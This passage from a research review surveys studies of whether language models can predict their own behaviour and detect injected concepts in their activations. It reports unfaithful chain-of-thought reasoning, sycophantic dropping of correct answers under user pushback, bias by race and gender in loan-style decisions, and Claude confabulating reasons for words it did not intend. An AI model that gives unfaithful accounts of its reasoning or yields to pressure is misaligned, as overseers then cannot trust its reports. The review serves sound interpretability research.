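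The trained models also learned roughly how likely their alternative responses were, even though their training examples gave only each model's most likely response. When Llama predicted the second letter of the next animal in a list, training cut the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23 points to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's responses, had a gap of 21.3 points. But GPT-4o was better at predicting which ethical option Llama would choose, with a gap of 19.5 points compared with Llama's 25.3.

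GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the four models and had a self-advantage of only 0.8 points. On the kinds of prompts used in training, stronger models predicted it better than it predicted itself. This fits the idea that privileged access appears only in more capable models, but one weak model doesn't establish a trend. Among the other three, Llama had the largest self-advantage, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the comparison cannot show how model size affects self-prediction.

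### Changed behaviour and longer responses

A model might do well on these tests because it memorised facts about its behaviour during training. To check this, Binder and colleagues finetuned the trained GPT-4o again, on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts too. The new examples contained no questions about what GPT-4o would do, so a model relying on memorised facts should have kept predicting its old responses.

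Where GPT-4o's responses had changed, its forecasts matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. GPT-4's forecasts also matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (33.6% against 12.2%), as did Llama's (30.4% against 19.5%), though less consistently across types of question. Binder and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's results were weaker, but the averages they report for it, 37.9% and 18.5%, are identical to its scores after and before the original training. These averages seem to come from the wrong experiment, so they can't help show whether the pattern changes with capability.

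Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" might work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then find the "u". If the same parameters produce both the response and the simulation, changing the response also changes the prediction.

This would also explain why the models struggled to predict anything further into their responses.

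| Accuracy after training | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 61.6% | 41.6% | 67.3% | 45.6% |
| Second word | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

A model writes its third word by running its network again for each piece of text, using what it has already written. It has to compress all those steps into one to predict that word immediately. This resembles Lloyd's time limit, except that more layers or better shortcuts might help here. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on the second and third words, but even GPT-4o predicted the third word less accurately than it would have by always guessing the most common third word.

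Most models also failed to beat such guessing when asked to predict the main character of a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive. Training on self-prediction did not help GPT-4o predict whether the question "Are you sure?" would change its answer, which is nearly the same question that Llama got wrong about pushback. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed close to 50%. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the training raised its score for predicting its own output from 0.26 to 0.41, but its overall score only from 0.47 to 0.48.

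These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be able to predict more about their own responses. But the results show that a model can be clearly better than another model at answering small questions about its own behaviour and still do poorly on the questions its users would ask.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that if models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, a model may predict itself best just because no other model is as similar to it. They therefore tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, for an advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity would produce.

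Song and colleagues' first experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference by computing the probability it assigned to each sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should match them more closely than they match the preferences of a nearly identical model. The experiment included such models, which differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

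The models' answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers matched the probabilities of closely related models about as well as its own, and the match was significantly worse only with unrelated models. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, also found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity between models would explain.

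Larger models' answers tended to match larger models' probabilities better, including those of models other than themselves. Raw accuracy alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of the effect of size. These models were like X in the invented table. Song and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models simply understand questions about language better.

Song and colleagues did no finetuning, so their result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who found little self-knowledge before finetuning. But it exposes a gap in the earlier experiment, which had no near-twins among its comparison models. A near-twin of Llama, trained on Llama's responses, might have predicted them as well as Llama did.

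Even then, I would hesitate to treat resemblance and privileged access as competing explanations, because if a model predicts itself by simulation, a very similar model should be able to predict it almost as well, and an exact copy would make the same forecasts. Lindsey takes a middle position, arguing that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that these experiments do not show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

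Song and a partly different team later proposed a definition of introspection that makes the comparison explicit. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any process that gives an AI system information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation.

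The definition replaces a looser one from Comşa and Shanahan, who require only that the internal state cause an accurate report. Song and colleagues illustrate their objection with an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report whether they have a fever, and their temperature caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

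Their experiment concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always answered "high" if the request was for a crazy sentence and "low" if it was for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and no better than chance. Temperature is an especially hard case, though, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model has to infer the setting from the text, much as an outsider would.

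A strict reading of the definition may also exclude the success Binder and colleagues reported. Anyone with access to Llama can send it the prompt and read the second letter of the response, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict that letter. Song and colleagues still cite that work as evidence of privileged self-access. The definition better suits forecasts of how a model behaves over hundreds of conversations, since running them all takes far more computation than asking one question.

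### Introspect-Bench

Models may have some self-advantage without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark called Introspect-Bench, with 796 items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its response, such as the third.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would favour after reasoning step by step.
- It reads a response it wrote earlier and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases.
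- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The advantage held even for Qwen3-235B, which was much worse at self-prediction than the other models.

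The published scores complicate this. One row, labelled "Self Introspection", presumably averages the models' scores on themselves, and the table compares it with the average of the ten named models.

| Task | Average of the ten models | "Self Introspection" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Predicting a choice in a dilemma | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Identifying the prompt | 43.4% | 39.1% |
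| Guessing from clues | 95.3% | 94.4% |

If that reading is right, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, but had no such advantage when working backwards from what they had written. The clue task is also too easy to show much difference between the models.

Scores don't rise consistently with model size. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 66.7%, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion, came last with 55.8%. Three successive Gemini Flash models improved only from 61.5% to 62.6%. It isn't clear whether these scores measure how well each model predicts itself or models in general, since Qwen3-235B ranks fourth despite its poor self-prediction, so they provide little evidence about whether a model's advantage in predicting itself grows. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable growth in self-specific knowledge at frontier scale in forecasts of behaviour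 across many situations.

Naphade and colleagues also tried to explain how models could learn to predict themselves without training on self-prediction. They finetuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly chosen words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. The finetuning made it better at answering, although the training data included no such questions. They conclude that when a model learns a response to a prompt, it also learns to answer questions about that response.

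A simpler explanation for the first word is that the model may just respond to the quoted prompt with the word it has learned. Binder and colleagues designed their questions to prevent this shortcut. Naphade and colleagues allowed only the 50 trained words as answers, which makes the shortcut more likely to succeed.

Their evidence on the dilemmas is harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2's forecast of the choice it would make after reasoning was much closer to its actual choice than its immediate answer was. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a forecast made one late layer draw on the prompt more evenly, instead of concentrating on a few words. Copying this pattern into a run without a forecast produced 23.9% of the shift in preference that asking for a forecast had caused. Perhaps the request simply makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, which would improve its self-prediction but might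 equally improve its predictions of other models.

### Does stated reasoning become less faithful with size?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if that account is true. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by altering the reasoning, for example by adding a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same regardless of these changes, the model probably didn't get it from the reasoning. They found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied.

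One measure that seems to show larger models knowing themselves less well is distorted by models' preferences for particular answer options. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines a version that compares a model's answers with and without its reasoning, and counts an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. By that measure, faithfulness rose in models of up to 13 billion parameters and fell in larger ones. But a weak model that favours option A will often choose A either way, and so look unfaithful. After the paper corrected for such preferences, the weaker models no longer had high unfaithfulness scores.

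If a model can answer an easy question without reasoning, removing the reasoning won't change its answer, even if the reasoning describes a valid way to reach it. Measured faithfulness may therefore fall in larger models because they can answer more questions without reasoning. Harder questions should reduce this effect, because the model needs the reasoning to answer them.

Later work hasn't settled how scale affects the faithfulness of self-explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found larger models were generally more faithful, and several studies that found models trained to reason were more faithful than other models. It also warns that findings in this area may conflict because researchers use different methods and models. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that scale makes self-explanations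 worse, and the later results are not much stronger evidence that it improves them.

### Whose explanations predict a model best?

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that gave the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting it, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its private reasoning, but it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering. Resemblance could explain this result too, since every comparison model came from a different family and a more similar model's explanations might have been just as useful.

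In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that models had no advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour when both were trained to do so. They began with odd behaviour in ordinary use, such as Gemma-3-27B misreading a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed its inputs `a` and `b`. They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour.

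Training clearly improved self-prediction, including on kinds of prompts the models had not trained on. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on examples of each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B also improved with training, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had received no such training. Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access only in the two small models, so their null result may not hold for large ones.

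### Predicting an answer without a piece of information

People often need to know what they would have decided if they hadn't known something, such as a job applicant's race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B could work this out about their own decisions. They wrote 65 scenarios, such as a loan application, that required a yes or no answer. Each had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. The model's answer to the last version shows what it would have said without the information.

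Christian and Mazor measured the distance between answers in log-odds. On this scale, a shift of 1.34 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 5.46 raises it to more than 99%.

| Average distance from the answer without race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
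| Answer as "if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Asking the models to imagine not knowing the person's race and gender moved their answers further from what they would have said without that information. The instructions also reduced some average differences between groups, so a model can look fairer overall while becoming worse at predicting itself. GPT-4.1 had the larger errors, but two models are too few to show a trend, and log-odds may not be comparable between the two.

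The models could get the right answer by sending the scenario, with race and gender removed, to a fresh copy of themselves. They usually adopted the copy's answer when they received it, but did so less reliably in a second experiment, where they had to take sides in disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. So a model may not act on a self-prediction even when the prediction is correct.

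Christian and Mazor suggest that scaling won't solve the problem, because as the model doing the simulating grows, so does the model it has to simulate. This is a reason to doubt that scale alone will help, but it isn't proof, because a larger model may be no harder to predict on this question, just as the larger counter's lamps were no harder to predict. If a model became less sensitive to race and gender as it grew, the question would become easier.

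### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

A model's explanations can also become more accurate than the ones it was trained on. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to an exam question would change if they removed a hint. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training. A second part of the training kept its behaviour close to this, but some answers still changed.

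The explanations followed these changes. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. When the researchers left out the part of the training that limited changes in behaviour, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

In another test, Qwen learned from explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour instead of its own. Correct explanations for the two models agreed in only 53% of cases, yet the explanations Qwen then gave still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's. They were less accurate, though, fitting Qwen's behaviour 69% of the time rather than 88%. Guo and colleagues think this effect requires training explanations that mostly agree with the model's current behaviour. When they replaced some explanations with random wrong ones,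 the effect appeared only with about 70% agreement or more. The Llama result suggests that this threshold isn't general, and some of their tests with different training settings are also evidence against the hypothesis.

The model could also explain behaviour for which it had seen no explanations. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions, but to explain only its answers to real ones. It then predicted how its answers to the nonsense questions would change if a hint were removed. Its predictions were 90.5% accurate, and 79.8% accurate on new nonsense questions. A model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted these answers no better than chance.

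To see what connected the explanations to the behaviour, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one exam question to another. In most places in the network where this changed the model's answer, it also changed the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model whose behaviour they had allowed to drift. These results support the idea that a model can explain itself by reusing the computation that produces its answers. Guo and colleagues found the same basic effect in other model families and sizes, although they trained each model on only one narrow type of explanation.

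## Can models report changes inside themselves? Tests from 2025

A model's correct prediction about itself may come from cues in the question or from knowledge that similar models share. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, controlled for both by changing a model's activations without changing the text. Nobody who sees only the text can tell that anything has changed, so a model that reliably reports the change must be using information from inside itself.

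### How concept injection works

Lindsey's method is concept injection, which means adding a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's activations and then asking the model whether it notices. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every piece of text. The experiment changes that list partway through:

1. To find the pattern for "bread", give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the list at one layer, just before the model answers. Then subtract the average list for the same prompt with other words.
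2. Start a new conversation and tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials.
3. Multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the list at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Ask the same question in other conversations without adding anything. If the model claims to detect a thought there, that is a false alarm.

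Suppose the list had only three numbers. If "bread" gives (5, 2, 1) and the average for other words is (4, 2, 3), the pattern is (1, 0, −2). At strength 2, the researcher adds (2, 0, −4) to the numbers the model has computed.

Adding this pattern makes the model more likely to say "bread", so naming the concept proves little. A "yes" is stronger evidence, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought. Lindsey counts a response as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept or something close to it, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has written about amphitheatres for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the responses.

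### What the Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with patterns for 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the newest and most capable, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine models raised a false alarm in 100 trials. In one example, Opus 4.1 was given a pattern taken from text in capital letters and reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

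Most trials failed. The model usually denied noticing anything when the injection was weak. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response, as when injecting "dust" led the model to remark on a faint speck of dust. Sometimes the model denied detecting a thought even though the concept was plainly affecting what it wrote. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

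To check whether injection simply makes the model say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions with the answer "no". Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. It also detected injections about as well (18% of 50 trials) when the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it wasn't claiming a detection just to have an excuse to mention the concept. When the prompt left out the explanation of injected thoughts and just asked whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. This version is closer to ordinary use, because chatbot users don't normally warn a model that somebody may be tampering with its network.

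The two most capable models did best on this and two related tests, so Lindsey suggests that introspection improves as models become more intelligent overall, and may develop further in future models. This is a leading statement of the view that scale improves self-knowledge, although "scale" here means capability or release generation rather than a known number of parameters.

The evidence for the trend comes from two closely related releases. Among the other seven models, success at detecting injections was not strongly related to capability. Lindsey also asked models to think about a word, or not to think about it, while writing an unrelated sentence. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and the difference was typically larger in the less capable models.

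Training also affected the results. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, raised many false alarms, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these raised false alarms too, but some older models did better in these versions than in their public ones, apparently because the public versions tended to avoid the task.

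### A failed replication on Llama-3.1-405B

A very large model from another company did not show the same ability, which suggests that size alone is not enough. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* (2026), an independent researcher injected two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", into Meta's model at five strengths. None of the 400 responses met all four of Lindsey's conditions, and the model raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

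At low strengths, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept in the middle of nonsense, such as a long run of the word "caps". Lindsey had found a range between these extremes where Opus could name the concept and still write coherently. The researcher tried finer steps in strength and three other layers but found no such range in Llama.

The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's assistant training, perhaps only in its most capable models. But the researcher also said the null result might be wrong because the model's parameters had to be rounded to fit on affordable hardware, the injection software was different, and two concepts may be too few. The last reason seems especially important, because Lindsey found that Opus missed some concepts at injection strengths that worked for others.

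In the comments, a reader suggested that open models appear to introspect because injection makes them less sure of their answers and pushes the injected concept into their text. Someone pointed out in reply that the evidence for this did not include any Anthropic model, so it could not explain Claude's results, and that only someone at Anthropic could run the decisive test.

The researcher may also have injected concepts at the wrong layers. The failed replication used layers 70, 84, 90 and 100 of the model's 126. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts and got the best results at layer 30. There, the model claimed to detect a thought in 31.7% of coherent responses and named the right concept in 12.9%. It raised no false alarms in 50 trials. At layer 80, its success rate was only 0.7%. At that rate,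 400 trials would yield about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time.

The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different injection strengths and judges. But Llama clearly can report injections under some conditions, so the null result doesn't show that only Anthropic's models have this ability. It shows how much a model's apparent self-knowledge can depend on where researchers test for it.

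### Noticing something without knowing what

When Llama claimed to detect a thought, it usually named the wrong concept or none. Its most common wrong guess was "apple", at 21%, which also made up 75% of the wrong guesses by Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B. Lederman and Mahowald found that when the models were wrong, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept. We would expect related words if the models could partly read the concept.

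Stopping the injection just before Qwen began to answer hardly changed how often Qwen detected something, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also tended to come later in its answers than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and that they name the right concept only because the continuing injection steers their output towards it.

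In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model can retain some information about an injected concept. They injected patterns into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking about them. The model almost always denied the injection, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of it that faded in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how such introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

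The model could also tell, better than chance, which of nine concepts they had injected. It answered with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to say the concept's name would not have produced the right answer. This is better evidence than an answer written while the injection is still active. But a leftover trace of "bread" might make that word stand out in the list without the model recognising bread as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that injections shifted answers to deliberately confusing questions by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

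### Yes answers without detection

Injection can also make models answer yes to absurd questions. At one setting, Qwen3-235B claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% of coherent responses that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias toward yes doesn't fully explain its reports of detection. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

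For a smaller model, the bias seems to explain the whole effect. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected patterns into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They measured how far each injection pushed the model towards "yes" on questions about injected thoughts and on questions with an obvious "no" answer, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference indistinguishable from zero.

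Real detection should affect the model's answer about injected thoughts far more than its answer about breathing underwater. The same correlation therefore can't be evidence that the model detects injections, although an appendix to the study presents it as such.

Lindsey's check on Opus counted "yes" answers, so it could have missed such a bias. Suppose an injection raises the log-odds of "yes" by 3. If they start at −10, the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which would probably not change the count. If they start at −2, it rises from 12% to 73%. The same injection could therefore leave answers to "Is the Earth flat?" unaffected and look like a detection on a question where the model is less certain. We don't know whether this happened in Claude. In the large open models that Lederman and Mahowald tested, injection made "yes" less likely on plain factual questions, which suggests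 that the bias isn't universal.

*Introspection or entropy?*, the source of the comment about uncertainty, measured such shifts in 14 open models. On average, injection pushed answers about injected thoughts no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions. Results varied widely between models, but larger models had no consistent advantage. In the Qwen family, for instance, injection shifted answers about injected thoughts by 4.14 more than factual answers in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 2.83 less in one with 32 billion.

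Another test asked models about one concept while injecting a different one. A model that can read the injected concept should be more likely to say yes when the two match, but none of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* objected in the comments that the injection stayed on while the models answered, which adds noise that could hide a real ability. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of testing models than against introspection in general.

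### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions by asking where the injection was, so a general push towards "yes" would not help the model. They showed it five or ten ordinary sentences, injected a pattern into one, and asked which sentence it was in. They repeated this with the injection in each sentence in turn, so a model that always answered "1" would score the same as guessing, 20% with five sentences and 10% with ten.

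They tried many combinations of layer and strength, and reported both peak accuracy, which is the score at the best combination, and average accuracy, which is the mean over all of them. A high peak shows that a model can locate the change under some conditions, and a high average shows that it can do so under most of those tested.

| Llama models | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
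| Five sentences, peak, untrained (chance 20%) | 20% or less | about 65% | about 88% |
| Ten sentences, peak, untrained (chance 10%) | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten sentences, average, untrained | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Ten sentences, average, after training | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |

The first three rows are some of the best evidence that size helps, because the models come from one family and the test rules out a simple bias towards yes. But there are only three models, all small, and their peaks and averages give very different impressions. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model had a perfect peak on the ten-sentence test but an average of only 14.4%. A model would get that average if it were always right on about one combination in twenty and guessed on the rest. The two peak rows are also hard to compare, because both larger models scored higher with ten sentences than with five,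 although ten should be harder, and the study doesn't explain why.

The training used examples of the model's own altered runs, each labelled with the correct sentence number. The smallest model improved by far the most and overtook the larger ones. However, the training injected patterns only at layers 0 to 15, which are all the layers of the smallest model but only about half of those in the larger two. The test also covered later layers, so the larger models had to locate changes in layers they hadn't been trained on. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models learn less about themselves.

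The ability also carried over, to some extent, to a task outside its training, in which the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, but its accuracy at the best combination rose from 49.9% to 100%.

Training can therefore give a small model an ability it otherwise lacks. Without that training, a larger model may have an advantage, but size doesn't put a fixed limit on what a model can report.

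### What inside the model produces the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, traced how Google's Gemma3-27B reports an injected thought. Some of the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of input, push it to answer "no" by default. The paper calls these features gates. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to a particular kind of change and suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "yes".

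To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model start its answer by claiming to detect a thought, it named the concept in 46.2% of trials with the gates reset and 57.7% with the gates left alone. Naming the concept therefore relies mostly on other parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect a change but cannot identify it.

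The gates also help explain why base models fail. Before assistant training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. Macar and colleagues then examined OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The model could first tell the two kinds of trial apart after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse responses. Training on good responses alone did not produce this ability, but training on pairs did, whatever subject the pairs covered.

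Two further changes improved detection in Gemma without making the model meaningfully larger. Removing the part of its activity that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single learned pattern to every run raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts the training had not included, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues think this pattern mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

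These gains are much larger than the differences between Claude releases. Opus 4 and 4.1 may therefore have done best partly because their training made them more likely to report a change, not because they were better at detecting it. Macar and colleagues do give some evidence that size helps. When they required answers in a rigid format, detection fell sharply in Gemma but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. But the two models come from different companies, so their training differs as well.

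In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in September how a model works out where a change is. They gave models a text with ten labelled words and injected a pattern at one of them or at none. The model had to give the word's label or answer "none", and they scored only the first thing it wrote. Guessing among the ten words would locate the injection 10% of the time.

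| Model | Located the injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size, and it depended heavily on the labels. Gemma located 84% of injections when the labels were digits in order, but only 39% when they were number words in a shuffled order. Zou and colleagues used the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the scores are higher than they would be for typical concepts.

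Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, mostly controlled whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, mostly controlled which word it named. To show the difference, they copied activity from two altered runs into an unaltered one. The gate heads' activity came from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' activity came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in at most 5%.

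The size of the internal change also mattered little. The concepts that a model located most accurately changed the gate heads only slightly more than other concepts did. The main difference was that the heads were better tuned to detect them. So a model may fail to report a large internal change because no part of it is set up to detect it.

### From noticing a change to knowing one's behaviour

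These experiments answer Singh and colleagues' objection that a correct self-report may reflect only the input. The input is the same with or without concept injection, so once researchers rule out the possibility that injection just makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, the report has to depend on something inside the model. At least some self-reports by language models are therefore grounded.

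But detecting an injected thought is very different from forecasting one's own behaviour. When Llama-3.3-70B forecast how it would respond to pushback, its activations contained nothing unusual to detect. The correct answer depended on how its parameters would respond to a message nobody had sent yet, so a model that detected every injection could still answer 0.

A model that detects only that something has changed is even further from a useful forecast. To predict whether it will give in to pressure or discriminate between applicants, it must identify both its internal state and the behaviour that state leads to. Opus often added vivid details about how an injected thought felt, which Lindsey warns may be invented.

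Another of Lindsey's experiments deals more directly with behaviour. The researchers made Claude appear to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But when they injected the pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" only afterwards, did not have the same effect. Claude was apparently checking its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word.

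This is a kind of knowledge about the model's own behaviour, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again showed it most strongly. But it concerns something the model has already done, and the experiment worked by making the model's account false. The effect was also strongest in a different layer from the detection of injected thoughts, so Lindsey concluded that the two abilities use different mechanisms. If so, a larger model could get better at noticing injections without getting better at explaining its past answers, let alone predicting future ones.

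Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanisms they found play any part in other kinds of self-knowledge. Researchers could test this by adding their learned pattern to Gemma, confirming that the model detects far more injections, and then checking whether its forecasts about pushback have also improved.

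## Do models describe themselves or AI assistants in general? Tests in 2026

Models can sometimes name a habit they were finetuned to have, even when the training data never named it. Betley, Bao and colleagues reported this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), using models that had never trained on reports about themselves. For example, a model finetuned only on examples of risky bets might call itself a risk-taker. The result was encouraging because general tendencies matter more to users than details such as the second letter of a reply.

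*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced behavioural self-awareness with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the simplest kind of add-on used in finetuning. It also found that adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations reproduced the full change in behaviour. Perhaps this finetuning works like a permanent concept injection. A pattern for risk could make a model both place riskier bets and describe itself as risk-seeking, and the description would be true even though the model had never examined its bets. Each pattern was also specific to one kind of behaviour, which is evidence against a general ability to describe oneself.

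Most of the behaviour users want to know about comes from a model's ordinary training rather than from a single recent change. A model's claim that it would rarely give in to pushback may therefore repeat what its training text contained about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar designed their September 2026 study to find out whether models' forecasts describe the models themselves or AI assistants in general.

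### From a question to a score

The study tested three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before its answers. With the six smaller models, this makes twelve entries.

The pushback test, one of the nine evaluations, measures a form of sycophancy: how often the model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees. For each exam subject, the researchers measured this rate on 20 questions and obtained the model's own forecast of it. They calculated the correlation between the measured and forecast rates across 23 of the 57 subjects, after using the other 34 to choose the wording of their prompts and other settings.

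A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates. The invented System B, whose predictions were all ten points too low, would score 1, and System C, which ranked the subjects backwards, would score −1. Blandfort and Pawar gave constant predictions a score of 0, so Llama scored 0 for predicting 0% in every subject.

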